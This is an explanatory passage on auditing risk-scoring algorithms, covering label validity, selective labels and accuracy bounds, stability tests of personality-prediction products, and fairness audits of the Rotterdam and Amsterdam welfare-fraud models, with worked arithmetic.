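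Intervention effects occur when the earlier decision changed the outcome. If a school tutored pupils who were likely to fail, and many of them passed, a model trained on the results would predict that similar pupils are at low risk of failing. The school might then stop tutoring the pupils who benefit most from it.

The list also includes selective labels, which the next section covers. Selection bias makes these worse, because past decision-makers did not choose at random whose outcomes were recorded. Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that models predicting re-arrest work less well for groups that judges had refused bail more often, which left less data about them.

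Confounding occurs when something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. A social worker may send an investigator because of a circumstance a caller described on the phone, and that circumstance may also make harm to the child more likely. Statisticians can often correct for the way past decisions were made, but not fully if they can't see what the decisions were based on.

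An auditor can sometimes spot measurement error from the label's definition. For the other four, the auditor needs to know who made the earlier decisions and why, which a training file seldom records. The city in the running example could hand over every case file and still leave out the instructions its investigators followed.

Guerdan and colleagues also recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which requires no data. The auditor imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what would still be wrong. For example, a perfect predictor of medical costs would still miss sick people who get little care, and a perfect predictor of investigators' decisions would repeat their mistakes. Improving the model's accuracy won't remove any serious worries that remain.

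When several proxies are available, an auditor can check a model trained on one against the others. Good results on all of them are evidence that the label is a fair substitute, though the proxies may share a fault. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS would probably agree with other tools that also use arrests, which would provide no evidence about crimes the police missed.

### Refuting validity by changing what should not matter

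An auditor can sometimes show that a score is invalid without knowing any correct answers, by changing something that should not affect the score and checking whether the score changes.

Jacobs and Wallach describe a case from Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income over a period that began on the date of the claim. Someone whose employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. Jacobs and Wallach suggest that the developers might have caught this error by moving the start date and checking whether the calculated income stayed the same. An outside auditor could run the same check with invented claimants.

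*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) applied this reasoning to two commercial products, Humantic AI and Crystal. Both took a job applicant's CV or LinkedIn profile and returned scores for personality traits such as dominance and steadiness, which employers could use to rank candidates. The companies disclosed little about their models and no training data. The researchers bought ordinary memberships for about $3,000 in total and submitted material from 94 graduate students at New York University between November 2020 and September 2021.

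The researchers tested assumptions the vendors had made, not whether any student was really dominant or steady. For instance, the vendors let an employer rank one candidate's CV against another's LinkedIn profile, which makes sense only if both sources give the same person roughly the same score. For each such assumption, the researchers scored the students twice and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if both put the students in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They required a correlation of at least 0.90, a conventional minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across the traits.

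| What changed between the two scores | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the same CV | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| A month's delay, same CV | identical | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile in place of CV | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| A link to LinkedIn added to the CV | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile scored again 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

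In two cases, Crystal's steadiness score rose from about 30 to about 60 when the CV was a PDF instead of plain text, and in two others it fell by about half. At least one score in each pair must be wrong, however steadiness is defined. The researchers also found out why a LinkedIn link had such a large effect on Humantic AI's output. Once the system had processed a document containing both an email address and a LinkedIn link, it associated the two, and it would then return a full personality profile for an otherwise blank page containing that email address.

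The range for Humantic AI's two sources comes from only the 27 students whose CVs did not mention LinkedIn. The researchers scored the CVs with and without links about four months apart, so an update to the model could explain part of the difference. The last row is also harder to interpret because people edit their LinkedIn profiles over most of a year. But Crystal scored the CVs and the LinkedIn profiles on the same day, and correlations of 0.23 to 0.53 are far too low for an employer to treat the two as interchangeable. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions.

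If both products had passed the stability test, the researchers still could not have concluded that the products were valid, because a program that scored applicants by the number of letters in their surname would also be perfectly stable.

### Testing whether a score tracks something else

A stable score may still measure the wrong thing. Coston, who led the 2022 paper on validity, has proposed a statistical test of discriminant validity to detect this. The auditor names something the model should not predict, such as race, and one or more acceptable proxies for the real target, such as later grades. The auditor then checks whether the model predicts the acceptable proxies better.

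1. Using some of the records, convert the model's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome. The same score might become a 60 per cent chance of good grades and a 95 per cent chance of being white.
2. For each remaining person, calculate how far each probability was from the truth. This is the loss.
3. Compare the losses. With a single acceptable proxy, take the difference for each person, *loss on race − loss on grades*, and test whether it is reliably above zero. With several, rank the outcomes for each person from best to worst predicted, and test whether race tends to come lower than chance would put it.

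For a white student with good grades and the probabilities above, the squared-error loss is 0.05² = 0.0025 on race and 0.4² = 0.16 on grades. The first minus the second is negative, so the model predicted race better for this student.

The model passes if it predicts race reliably worse than it predicts the acceptable proxies. Coston set the test so that a model that predicts the forbidden trait, here race, at least as well as the proxies should pass no more than 5 per cent of the time. Failing is inconclusive, since the model may be tracking race or the sample may have been too small.

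Coston tried the test on data about American law students. The model used admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether students would get above-median grades in their first year. The acceptable proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which, compared with these three outcomes, was the worst predicted for 46 per cent of students and the best predicted for 2 per cent. It failed for race, which was the best predicted for 91 per cent. A version that Coston trained to hide race from its internal calculations also failed.

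The result for race needs some care, because 93 per cent of the students in the data were white. After step 1, a model with no information about individual students would give each one a 93 per cent chance of being white and a 50 per cent chance of above-median first-year grades. For a white student, the squared errors would be about 0.005 for race and 0.25 for grades. The error would therefore be smaller for race than for grades for 93 per cent of students, even though the model could not distinguish students by race. Coston includes the conversion step to stop differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the comparison, but it doesn't seem to prevent the distortion.

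Other evidence supports the finding for the original model. Its AUROC, which does not depend on how common each outcome is, was 0.89 for race, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for the bar exam. It is less clear that the version trained to hide race should have failed.

The second trial used COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with re-arrest within two years as the acceptable proxy. In separate comparisons, Coston tested whether the scores predicted re-arrest better than they predicted being under 25 or being Black. Both comparisons failed, the one for race narrowly (p = 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025) and the one for age by a wide margin. The make-up of the data may also have affected the age result, since even among the tenth of defendants with the highest scores, only a third were under 25.

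Passing the test would have shown little about crime because, as Coston says, a model can predict re-arrest better than race even if re-arrest is a poor measure of offending.

The test requires an acceptable proxy for the true target, though not the target itself, and data on the trait in question for every person. The welfare auditor could not run it because the files have no labels. If the city restored only the investigators' decisions, the auditor could at least check whether the scores track those decisions better than they track, say, being a single parent.

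### When there may be no fact to be right about

Checking whether an output is valid assumes that the thing it claims to measure exists, which may not be true. An applicant's "suitability" may be only an employer's preference, in which case no record could show a suitability score to be mistaken. Psychologists have disagreed about whether personality is meaningful and measurable. Risk raises a similar difficulty for individuals. If a man is given a 30 per cent risk of reoffending, whether he reoffends can't prove that figure wrong.

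Validity is fairly simple to define for a score that estimates the risk of reoffending. If 1,000 people each have a score of 30 per cent, about 300 of them should reoffend, and an auditor with the outcomes can count how many did.

Suitability is harder, because people mean different things by it. Jacobs and Wallach call such constructs "essentially contested". They ask developers to state which meaning they have adopted, because they think it is impractical to require everyone to agree on a single meaning before measuring it, as some traditions in social science do. The choice of meaning is then a dispute about values, which they want people to conduct openly rather than through arguments over formulas. Once a company has said that "suitable" means "likely to stay two years", an auditor can check who stayed for two years.

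Rhea and colleagues tested only what the vendors assumed, so they did not have to decide whether personality is real. If the scores depend on the file format, they are not valid measurements of personality under any view of personality.

This works much better for refuting a claim than for supporting one. The maker of the health tool could have truthfully claimed that its scores predicted costs, and the tool would have passed an audit of that claim. But the hospitals were using the scores to find sick people. So the auditor has to look at how people use a score as well as what its developer promises, and test a claim close to that use.

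For the welfare model, the city and the auditor might agree in advance to treat the scores as valid if at least 80 per cent of recipients who score 0.8 or more received more than the rules allowed, for whatever reason. This criterion doesn't test for fraud, so the city couldn't use a favourable result to accuse anyone of it. But the auditor could check the criterion against payment records, at least for recipients whose payments somebody had examined.

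## Estimating accuracy when outcomes are missing

The recipients whose payments someone has examined are seldom a representative sample of everyone the model scored, because someone chose them for a reason, often their score. This problem, known as selective labels, is also common outside welfare. A bank, for instance, finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan.

Economists were writing about selectively observed data in the 1970s. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the name "selective labels", using American bail hearings as its example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the court learns whether the defendant would turn up only if the judge releases them. A researcher can therefore test how well an algorithm predicts missed court dates only on people whom judges chose to release.

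### What 300 wrong claims can show

A tool might score 10,000 benefit claims and flag 1,000 of them. If investigators examine only those 1,000 and find that 300 are wrong, the tool's precision (the share of flagged claims that are wrong) is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 30 per cent. Its false discovery rate is the remaining 70 per cent.

The city will probably also want to know how many of the wrong claims the tool caught:

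share caught = 300 ÷ (300 + wrong claims among the 9,000 unflagged)

Nobody has looked at the 9,000, so the unknown number could be anything from 0 to 9,000.

| Wrong claims among the 9,000 unflagged | Share of all wrong claims that the tool caught | Share of all 10,000 claims that it sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 ÷ 300 = 100% | 93% |
| 90 (1 in 100) | 300 ÷ 390 = 77% | 92% |
| 450 (5 in 100) | 300 ÷ 750 = 40% | 89% |
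| 2,700 (30 in 100) | 300 ÷ 3,000 = 10% | 66% |
| 9,000 (all) | 300 ÷ 9,300 = 3% | 3% |

If 30 per cent of the unflagged claims are also wrong, the tool has done no better than choosing 1,000 claims at random, and if the rate is higher, it has done worse. The auditor's only reliable figure, the precision of 30 per cent, is compatible with every row.

Reading the code does not narrow this range, because the tool would flag the same 1,000 claims whether the other 9,000 were all right or all wrong. The tool's own scores don't narrow it either. An average score of 0.02 among the unflagged claims implies that 180 of them are wrong, but the auditor is there to check whether such predictions are accurate. A larger batch would not help. With 100,000 claims in the same proportions, the range would still be 3 to 100 per cent, because the unflagged claims would still be unchecked.

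An auditor can still work out exactly how a stricter version of the tool would have performed, such as one that flagged only the 500 highest scores, because investigators examined all of those claims. The auditor can't do the same for a version that flagged 2,000, because some of those claims were never examined. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a microlender that D'Amour advised as a graduate student. When the model recommended refusing a loan that a human officer had approved, he could look up whether the borrower repaid, but when it recommended approving a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check.

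Investigating a random sample of the unflagged claims would narrow the range considerably. An auditor who can't arrange that must either report the full range or assume something about the uninvestigated claims.

### Reporting the range

An accuracy estimate of "between 3 and 100 per cent" is correct if the 300 findings are right, but the range is so wide that it is nearly useless to a city deciding whether to keep the tool.

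Even a weak assumption can narrow the range. If the auditor assumes that flagged claims are wrong at least as often as unflagged ones, then at most 2,700 of the unflagged claims are wrong, and the bottom of the range rises from 3 to 10 per cent. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops a general method for calculating such bounds under different restrictions on how decision-makers select cases. In the benefits example, however, the auditor would be assuming that the tool is no worse than chance, which may be what the city wants to find out.

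The range shrinks much more when the question is which of two systems is better. D'Amour's article explains a 2025 paper in which Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out how precisely one can compare an untried system with the one in use. Cases that both systems would treat alike drop out of the comparison, even if nobody knows their outcomes. Uncertainty remains only in cases where the untried system would have revealed an outcome and the existing one did not. In lending, these are the applicants whom officers refused and the AI would accept.

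In the claims example, a vendor offers the city a replacement tool that also flags 1,000 claims, including 900 that the old tool flagged. Investigators found 20 wrong claims among the 100 that the new tool would drop, so it still catches 280 of the 300 wrong claims the old tool caught. Its 100 new flags could include anywhere from 0 to 100 wrong claims. The new tool therefore catches between 280 and 380 wrong claims, which is between 7 per cent fewer and 27 per cent more than the old one. Both tools pass over the same 8,900 claims, so any errors there count equally against both, but the auditor still cannot tell whether either tool catches most of the wrong claims or hardly any.

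If the city divides incoming claims at random between two tools and investigates every claim they flag, it can compare the tools exactly, apart from sampling error. The two halves contain about the same proportion of wrong claims, so if the tools flag equally many claims, the one that finds more wrong claims is catching a larger share of them. D'Amour adds that using records from both halves also narrows the range for a third, untried system, and does so better than comparing it only with the more permissive of the two tools, which Lakkaraju and colleagues had suggested earlier. These results require that a case's outcome depend only on the decision, not on whether a person or a machine made it.

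### Assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones

Auditors who want a single figure usually have to estimate the missing outcomes from the recorded ones. The crudest way is to apply the 30 per cent error rate among the 1,000 flagged claims to all 10,000, which gives 3,000 wrong claims, of which the tool caught 10 per cent. But the tool flagged those 1,000 because they looked suspicious, so there is no reason to expect the rest to have the same error rate.

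A better way is to compare like with like. Let 2,000 of the claims come from self-employed people and 8,000 from employees. Investigators examined 800 of the self-employed claims and found 280 wrong, and examined 200 of the employees' claims and found 20 wrong. Each examined self-employed claim then stands for 2.5 claims, and each examined employee's claim stands for 40:

estimated wrong claims = (280 × 2.5) + (20 × 40) = 700 + 800 = 1,500

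On this estimate, the tool caught 300 of 1,500, or 20 per cent. The estimate assumes that, among claims with the same recorded features, whether a claim was examined is unrelated to whether it was wrong. Statisticians call this assumption selection on observables. The method also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of claim had some chance of being examined.

It is very hard to satisfy both at once when the tool flags everything above a fixed cut-off. Among the self-employed, the 800 examined claims are the ones that scored highest. If the scores predict errors at all, the other 1,200 are wrong less often, and the estimate of 700 is too high. Grouping claims by everything the tool takes into account would not fix this, because the tool treats identical claims identically. Each of these finer groups would be either wholly flagged or wholly unflagged, and the unflagged groups would contain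 no examined claims to learn from.

Human officials are less consistent, so they more often examine some cases of a given kind and skip others. Even so, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) calls the overlap assumption "rarely reasonable" in this setting, because cases that people find very easy to reject never appear in the labelled data. The paper's remedy is to fill in a bad outcome for cases that several experts would consistently reject. This works if the experts are right whenever they agree, but if they share a prejudice, the filled-in outcomes will reproduce it.

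Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, rely on both assumptions in a method that they tried out on records from American intensive-care units. They wanted to estimate how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another with different patients, when the outcome was a laboratory result that existed only if a clinician had ordered the test. Their starting point is to weight the model's error on each tested patient at the first hospital:

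weight = (how much commoner such patients are at the new hospital) ÷ (chance that a clinician tests such a patient)

They then refine the estimate with a second model, which predicts the size of the error from the patient's features, so that moderate mistakes in either part affect the estimate less. When they simulated the outcomes, and so knew the true value, their estimate was closer to it on average than estimates from methods that corrected only for the different patients or only for the missing tests.

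On the real laboratory results, the correction mattered for some outcomes but not others. For a blood marker of heart trouble, the corrected estimate of the model's error was significantly higher than the uncorrected one at two of the three new hospitals. Nobody can check the corrected estimate, because the untested patients have no results. Officials and clinicians also act on things that nobody wrote down, such as a person's manner in an interview, and selection on observables fails if those things also affect the outcome. In a separate simulation, Ulichney and Coston added a hidden factor that affected both who got a label and the outcome, and every method they tried became more biased as the factor grew stronger. The records provide no direct way to test for such a factor.

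### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

When several people make the same kind of decision, differences in how strict they are provide another source of evidence. A defendant jailed by one judge might have been released by another, who did release similar defendants whose outcomes are known. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used these differences to compare judges with an algorithm that predicted who would miss a court date, using data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Which judge heard a case depended on who was working that day, so within the same courthouse, day of the week and year, lenient and strict judges saw much the same mix of defendants.

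The comparison starts with defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges released, since the court knows what those people did. The researchers ranked them by the algorithm's predicted risk and calculated what would have happened if the judges had also jailed the riskiest, up to the jailing rate of stricter judges, so they never had to guess what a jailed person would have done. Stricter judges jailed an extra 13 per cent of defendants and had 18.7 per cent fewer missed court dates. If they had jailed the same number in order of predicted risk, they could have had 32.9 per cent fewer.

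This is a good design, but it tests the algorithm only as a way of being stricter. The researchers also estimated what would happen if the algorithm made all the decisions, which would mean releasing some people whom judges had jailed. They filled in the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released, which again required assuming selection on observables. Under that assumption, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by about a quarter at the same jailing rate, or jailed about 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed dates.

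Kleinberg and colleagues give reasons to think hidden information did not distort these figures much. They got broadly similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about that information. They also trained a second model to predict judges' decisions using only the recorded facts, and its decisions were better than the judges' own. If judges had been making good use of information outside the record, their decisions should have been better than the model's. This evidence is persuasive for New York bail hearings, but an auditor of welfare investigations would need to show separately that hidden information had little effect there.

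The same reasoning can be applied to the benefit claims. Suppose the city sends claims at random to two offices that use the tool with different cut-offs. North investigates 1,000 of its 10,000 claims and finds 300 wrong, as before. South investigates 2,000 of its 10,000 and finds 400 wrong. Since the two batches are alike, at least about 400 of North's claims must be wrong, and at most about 8,400, because South found 1,600 claims to be in order. North therefore catches between 300 ÷ 8,400 and 300 ÷ 400 of its wrong claims, or about 4 to 75 per cent. The top of the range is much lower than before, but the bottom has barely changed. To raise the bottom, an office would have to investigate most of its claims. The approach suits bail better than welfare because lenient judges release many of the people they see.

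Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove that bounds of this kind are the best available without further assumptions. They also show what it would take to get an exact answer. With two offices, their formula reduces to:

share of all claims that are wrong = (difference in wrong claims found) ÷ (difference in claims investigated)

Here that is (400 − 300) ÷ (2,000 − 1,000), or 10 per cent, which would mean that each batch has 1,000 wrong claims and that 30 per cent of them are caught. The formula wrongly treats the 1,000 extra claims that South investigated as typical of all 10,000, when they are the ones that scored just below North's cut-off.

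More generally, the exact answer requires that nothing officials know beyond the records affects both how much their decisions differ and how the case turns out. Chen, Li and Mao think this will often be implausible. In an experiment with 10,459 home loans and ten simulated loan officers, models they trained using only ranges tended to predict repayment better than models trained using the exact formula, even when the simulation met the stricter condition. They suggest that the ratio in the exact formula is hard to estimate from realistic amounts of data.

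Random assignment can also fail. Many agencies send their most doubtful files to their most experienced staff. A strict official may then have a high hit rate because they received more doubtful files, so the comparison between officials is no longer valid.

### Looking for a better tool

Regulators sometimes care less about a tool's accuracy than about whether a fairer tool could be just as accurate. American employment law, for example, can make a hiring practice unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer as well with less discriminatory effect. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask when an auditor can determine whether a fairer, equally accurate tool is possible despite missing outcomes.

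One approach evaluates a tool by its error rate in each of two groups and by the gap between the shares of each group that it flags. A tool is on the "fairness-accuracy frontier" if no alternative using the same inputs could improve one of these three measures without worsening another. The gap can be calculated without outcomes, so missing outcomes affect only the error rates.

Liu and colleagues' main result requires no assumption about why outcomes are missing. An auditor fills in every missing outcome with the existing tool's prediction, so that the tool makes no mistakes on those cases, and then looks for an alternative that still makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap. For example, an alternative might disagree with the tool about 300 people in one group. Of the 200 with recorded outcomes, the alternative is right about 170 and wrong about 30. Even if it is wrong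 about all 100 of the others, it makes 40 fewer mistakes than the tool. Any other outcomes for those 100 people would favour it more. They prove that if no set of missing outcomes could put the tool on the frontier, a single alternative beats it under all of them, and they show how to construct it.

If the search finds no such alternative, the auditor learns only that the tool might be on the frontier. The result also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and requires some recorded outcomes of both sorts for every kind of case, so it doesn't apply to the 10,000 claims, where whole categories went unexamined. Liu and colleagues show that an auditor who can assume both selection on observables and overlap can determine the frontier exactly, for many other measures of error and fairness. Under the same assumptions, they also provide a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

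The October draft does not apply the result to real data, and the software and a test for the version without assumptions are still in preparation. A regulator could use the result to show that a company should have chosen a different tool, but not to determine how often the current tool is right.

### When the recorded outcomes are off as well

Every calculation above assumes that the count of 300 wrong claims is correct. Even if "wrong" is the right thing to measure, the count may be inaccurate because the tool influenced it.

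Flagging a claim can change whether it is still wrong when it is investigated. If the city writes to each flagged claimant before the investigator opens the file, some of them will correct their forms. If 400 of the 1,000 flagged claims were wrong when the tool scored them, and 100 claimants then corrected theirs, the records would show 300 wrong claims and a precision of 30 per cent instead of 40. An intervention can also distort different outcome measures in opposite directions. Guerdan and colleagues point out that enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise the patient's costs while improving their health. If a model had picked out this patient, its choice would look right to an auditor who checked it against costs but wrong to one who checked it against later illness.

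The score can also bias investigators. Whether two people are living as a couple, for example, is partly a matter of judgement, and an investigator who sees a score of 0.9 on the file may decide a doubtful case against the claimant. If only 200 of the flagged claims were wrong and investigators mistakenly counted another 100 as wrong, the true precision is 20 per cent. The share caught could then be as low as 200 ÷ 9,200, or about 2 per cent, which is outside the range that was supposed to cover every possibility.

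There is decent evidence that officials follow algorithmic recommendations. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same decision. The judges were deciding on release, not making findings of fact, so this is only indirect evidence about investigators. But investigators have much the same reason to worry about blame if they clear a high-scoring claim that later proves fraudulent.

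An auditor can't detect this by studying the case files. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that, for diagnoses, records alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labelling, and that finding out may take a specially designed experiment. The auditor can at least ask how the labels were produced. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a 2024 set of recommendations, calls for documentation that explains who decided on the labels and how they produced them, and that marks any labels left to individual discretion. For the welfare office, the auditor would also want to know whether investigators could see the score when they made their findings.

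## Testing two welfare-fraud models for bias, with and without outcomes

Rotterdam and Amsterdam each let journalists test a model for choosing which welfare cases to investigate. In Rotterdam, reporters from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports could run the model on real people's records but couldn't find out which of those people had broken the rules. In Amsterdam, they had results for each group, but only as totals. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use.

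### Rotterdam: who gets flagged

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk and investigated about the top 1,000 each year. Some investigations were document checks and others involved home visits. The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the numbers produced by many small decision trees. Each tree put a person's data through up to nine tests, with each result determining the next test and the last result determining the tree's number. The model had 500 trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the ones before it. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, language, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

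The reporters needed nearly two years to get the files. The city released its code early on but withheld the trained model, arguing that fraudsters could use it to game the system. The reporters replied that people can hardly change their age, the most influential input, according to Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023). The city agreed to release the model after an appeal hearing. It never agreed to release the training data, but it sent the reporters a web page with charts of each input, and the page's source code turned out to contain the training records, without the labels showing whether each person had broken the rules.

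The reporters used the model and the records to run two tests. The simpler one was for statistical parity, which means that the model flags different groups at equal rates. They scored everyone in the training data, treated the highest-scoring tenth as flagged, and compared the rates across groups.

The other test changes one trait and keeps everything else the same. To test gender, the reporters made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Any difference in scores must therefore come from how the model uses gender. The two tests often gave different results.

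| Trait | Comparing real records | Changing only that trait |
|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Parents 1.7 times over-represented among the flagged | Parents of one child 1.09 times over-represented |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely |

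Most of the gap for parents came from characteristics that tend to accompany having children, such as having been in a relationship. The model penalised being a woman, but other differences between the men and women in the data partly hid this penalty, so an auditor who compared only average scores would have underestimated it.

Small penalties for individual traits also added up. When the reporters changed several traits together, the model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as it was to flag a single Dutch man.

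Changing traits can produce people who could not exist, such as someone who is not a parent but has two children. To avoid this, the reporters found more than 130 rules linking the inputs and changed linked inputs together. Some of the people they invented were still unusual, such as a person over 60 with a small child. A model's score for someone unlike anyone in its training data is weak evidence of how it treats real people.

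### What the Rotterdam tests could not settle

Lighthouse Reports states two main limits of its analysis. The reporters had no figures for accuracy by group, so they could show that women scored higher than men but not whether women had broken the rules more often. They could also test the model only on its own training data, which did not resemble the city's welfare recipients. About half the people in the data were labelled as having broken the rules, compared with 21 per cent of recipients the city investigated at random. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. The reporters expected the gaps to run in the same direction in the real population, but had less reason to trust their size.

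The city had measured the model's overall accuracy and found it only 50 per cent better than random selection, according to its internal documents. If that refers to the share of investigations that find a breach, then 100 random investigations would find 21 breaches and 100 chosen by the model would find about 32, so about 68 people would be investigated without a breach being found. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's accuracy curve for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but a 50 per cent improvement is small for a model with 315 inputs.

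Evidence about flagging rates can still have serious consequences. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch agency for student grants used students' age, type of education and distance from their parents' home to decide whom to check for improper claims. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that used totals from the national statistics office to compare how often the rule rated students with different migration backgrounds as high risk. The minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. Under European law, such an unequal effect can be lawful if the measure pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An organisation whose system produces a gap in flagging rates must therefore justify the system, and outcome data become important for that justification.

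A gap between groups also doesn't determine which inputs are acceptable. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports that a commission convened by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit reviewed each of Rotterdam's inputs. The commission rejected postcode, gender, number of children and assertiveness but accepted age, even though Lighthouse Reports had found that age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, more than gender or parenthood could.

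### Amsterdam: the same question with outcomes

Amsterdam designed its model, Smart Check, to avoid these problems. It screened new welfare applications and labelled some "investigation-worthy". It used only 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and did not use gender or nationality. The city willingly gave the reporters the model and its documentation, but data-protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records.

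To get round this, the reporters wrote the tests and sent the code to city staff, who ran it on the real records and returned only totals. The totals were the numbers of applicants in each group whom the model had rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly passed and wrongly passed. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this remote analysis as, to the newsroom's knowledge, the first of its kind.

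Lighthouse Reports published these percentages for the city's original model. The detection rate, the share of applicants worth investigating whom the model flagged, is calculated from the other percentages.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Who looks wronged | Could an auditor without outcomes compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch | Yes |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch | No |
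| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch | No |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch | No |
| Detection rate | 59% | 44% | Non-Dutch | No |

An auditor with Rotterdam's level of access could have filled in only the top row. The model has no nationality input, so it would have passed a test that changes only nationality, even though it flagged 53 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of the other.

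Blameless non-Dutch applicants have a strong complaint about the false positive rate, because the model flagged 44 per cent of them and only 26 per cent of blameless Dutch applicants. But flagged Dutch applicants could complain that the model flags them on weaker grounds, since their false discovery rate was higher. 40 per cent of flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33 per cent of flags on non-Dutch applicants. Both complaints are accurate, and both rates are calculated from the same four totals for each group.

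The outcomes also help to explain why the model flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants, a gap of 18 percentage points. The published figures imply that the base rate, the share of applicants who were investigation-worthy, was 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch applicants. If the model had applied its Dutch detection rate and false positive rate to the non-Dutch applicants, it would have flagged 37 per cent of them. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for only about 2 of the 18 percentage points. The other 16 come from different flagging rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants with the same recorded outcome.

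### Why the measures cannot all agree

The figures in that calculation seem to count strongly against the model, but they also support a defence of it. The defence starts from an identity that holds for any group and any model and can be derived in three steps. Chouldechova published it during the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending.

1. The people rightly flagged, as a share of the group, are *base rate × detection rate*.
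2. For every person rightly flagged, the model wrongly flags *false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate)* others. With a false discovery rate of one third, that is half a person.
3. The false positive rate is the number wrongly flagged divided by the number who should not be flagged, and those people make up *1 − base rate* of the group.

Putting the steps together gives:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate)] × detection rate

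To check this on Amsterdam's figures, the auditor first needs the base rates. Wrongly flagged people were 17.68 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88 per cent of those who should not have been flagged. The second group must therefore be 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40.3 per cent of the whole, which leaves a base rate of 59.7 per cent. The same division gives 47.0 per cent for Dutch applicants. Then:

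- Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439
- Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259

Both results match the published false positive rates, as they must if the arithmetic is right, because the base rates and detection rates come from the same figures. A more independent check is to multiply the share flagged by the false discovery rate, which should give the share wrongly flagged. For non-Dutch applicants, 53.04 per cent of 33.33 per cent is 17.68 per cent, as published. The Dutch figures also agree to within rounding.

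If a model had the same false discovery rate and the same detection rate for both groups, only the part of the formula containing the base rate would differ. That part is 1.482 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.888 for Dutch ones, so the false positive rate would have to be 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. In Amsterdam it was 1.70 times as high. A defender of the model could say that the gap was almost exactly what a model treating the groups equally in those two respects would have produced.

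So the model's critics and defenders can both be right about the numbers. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explained the COMPAS dispute in the same way. In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years, and the tool's false discovery rates were similar for both groups. Its false positive rates and detection rates therefore could not both be equal across the groups.

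A model that never flags anyone wrongly avoids this conflict, even if it misses some cases, because its false discovery rate and false positive rate are zero in both groups whatever the base rates are. The conflict is stricter for scores that have to mean the same probability in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such scores can have equal averages across groups, both among people who should be flagged and among people who should not, only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Even near-equality requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

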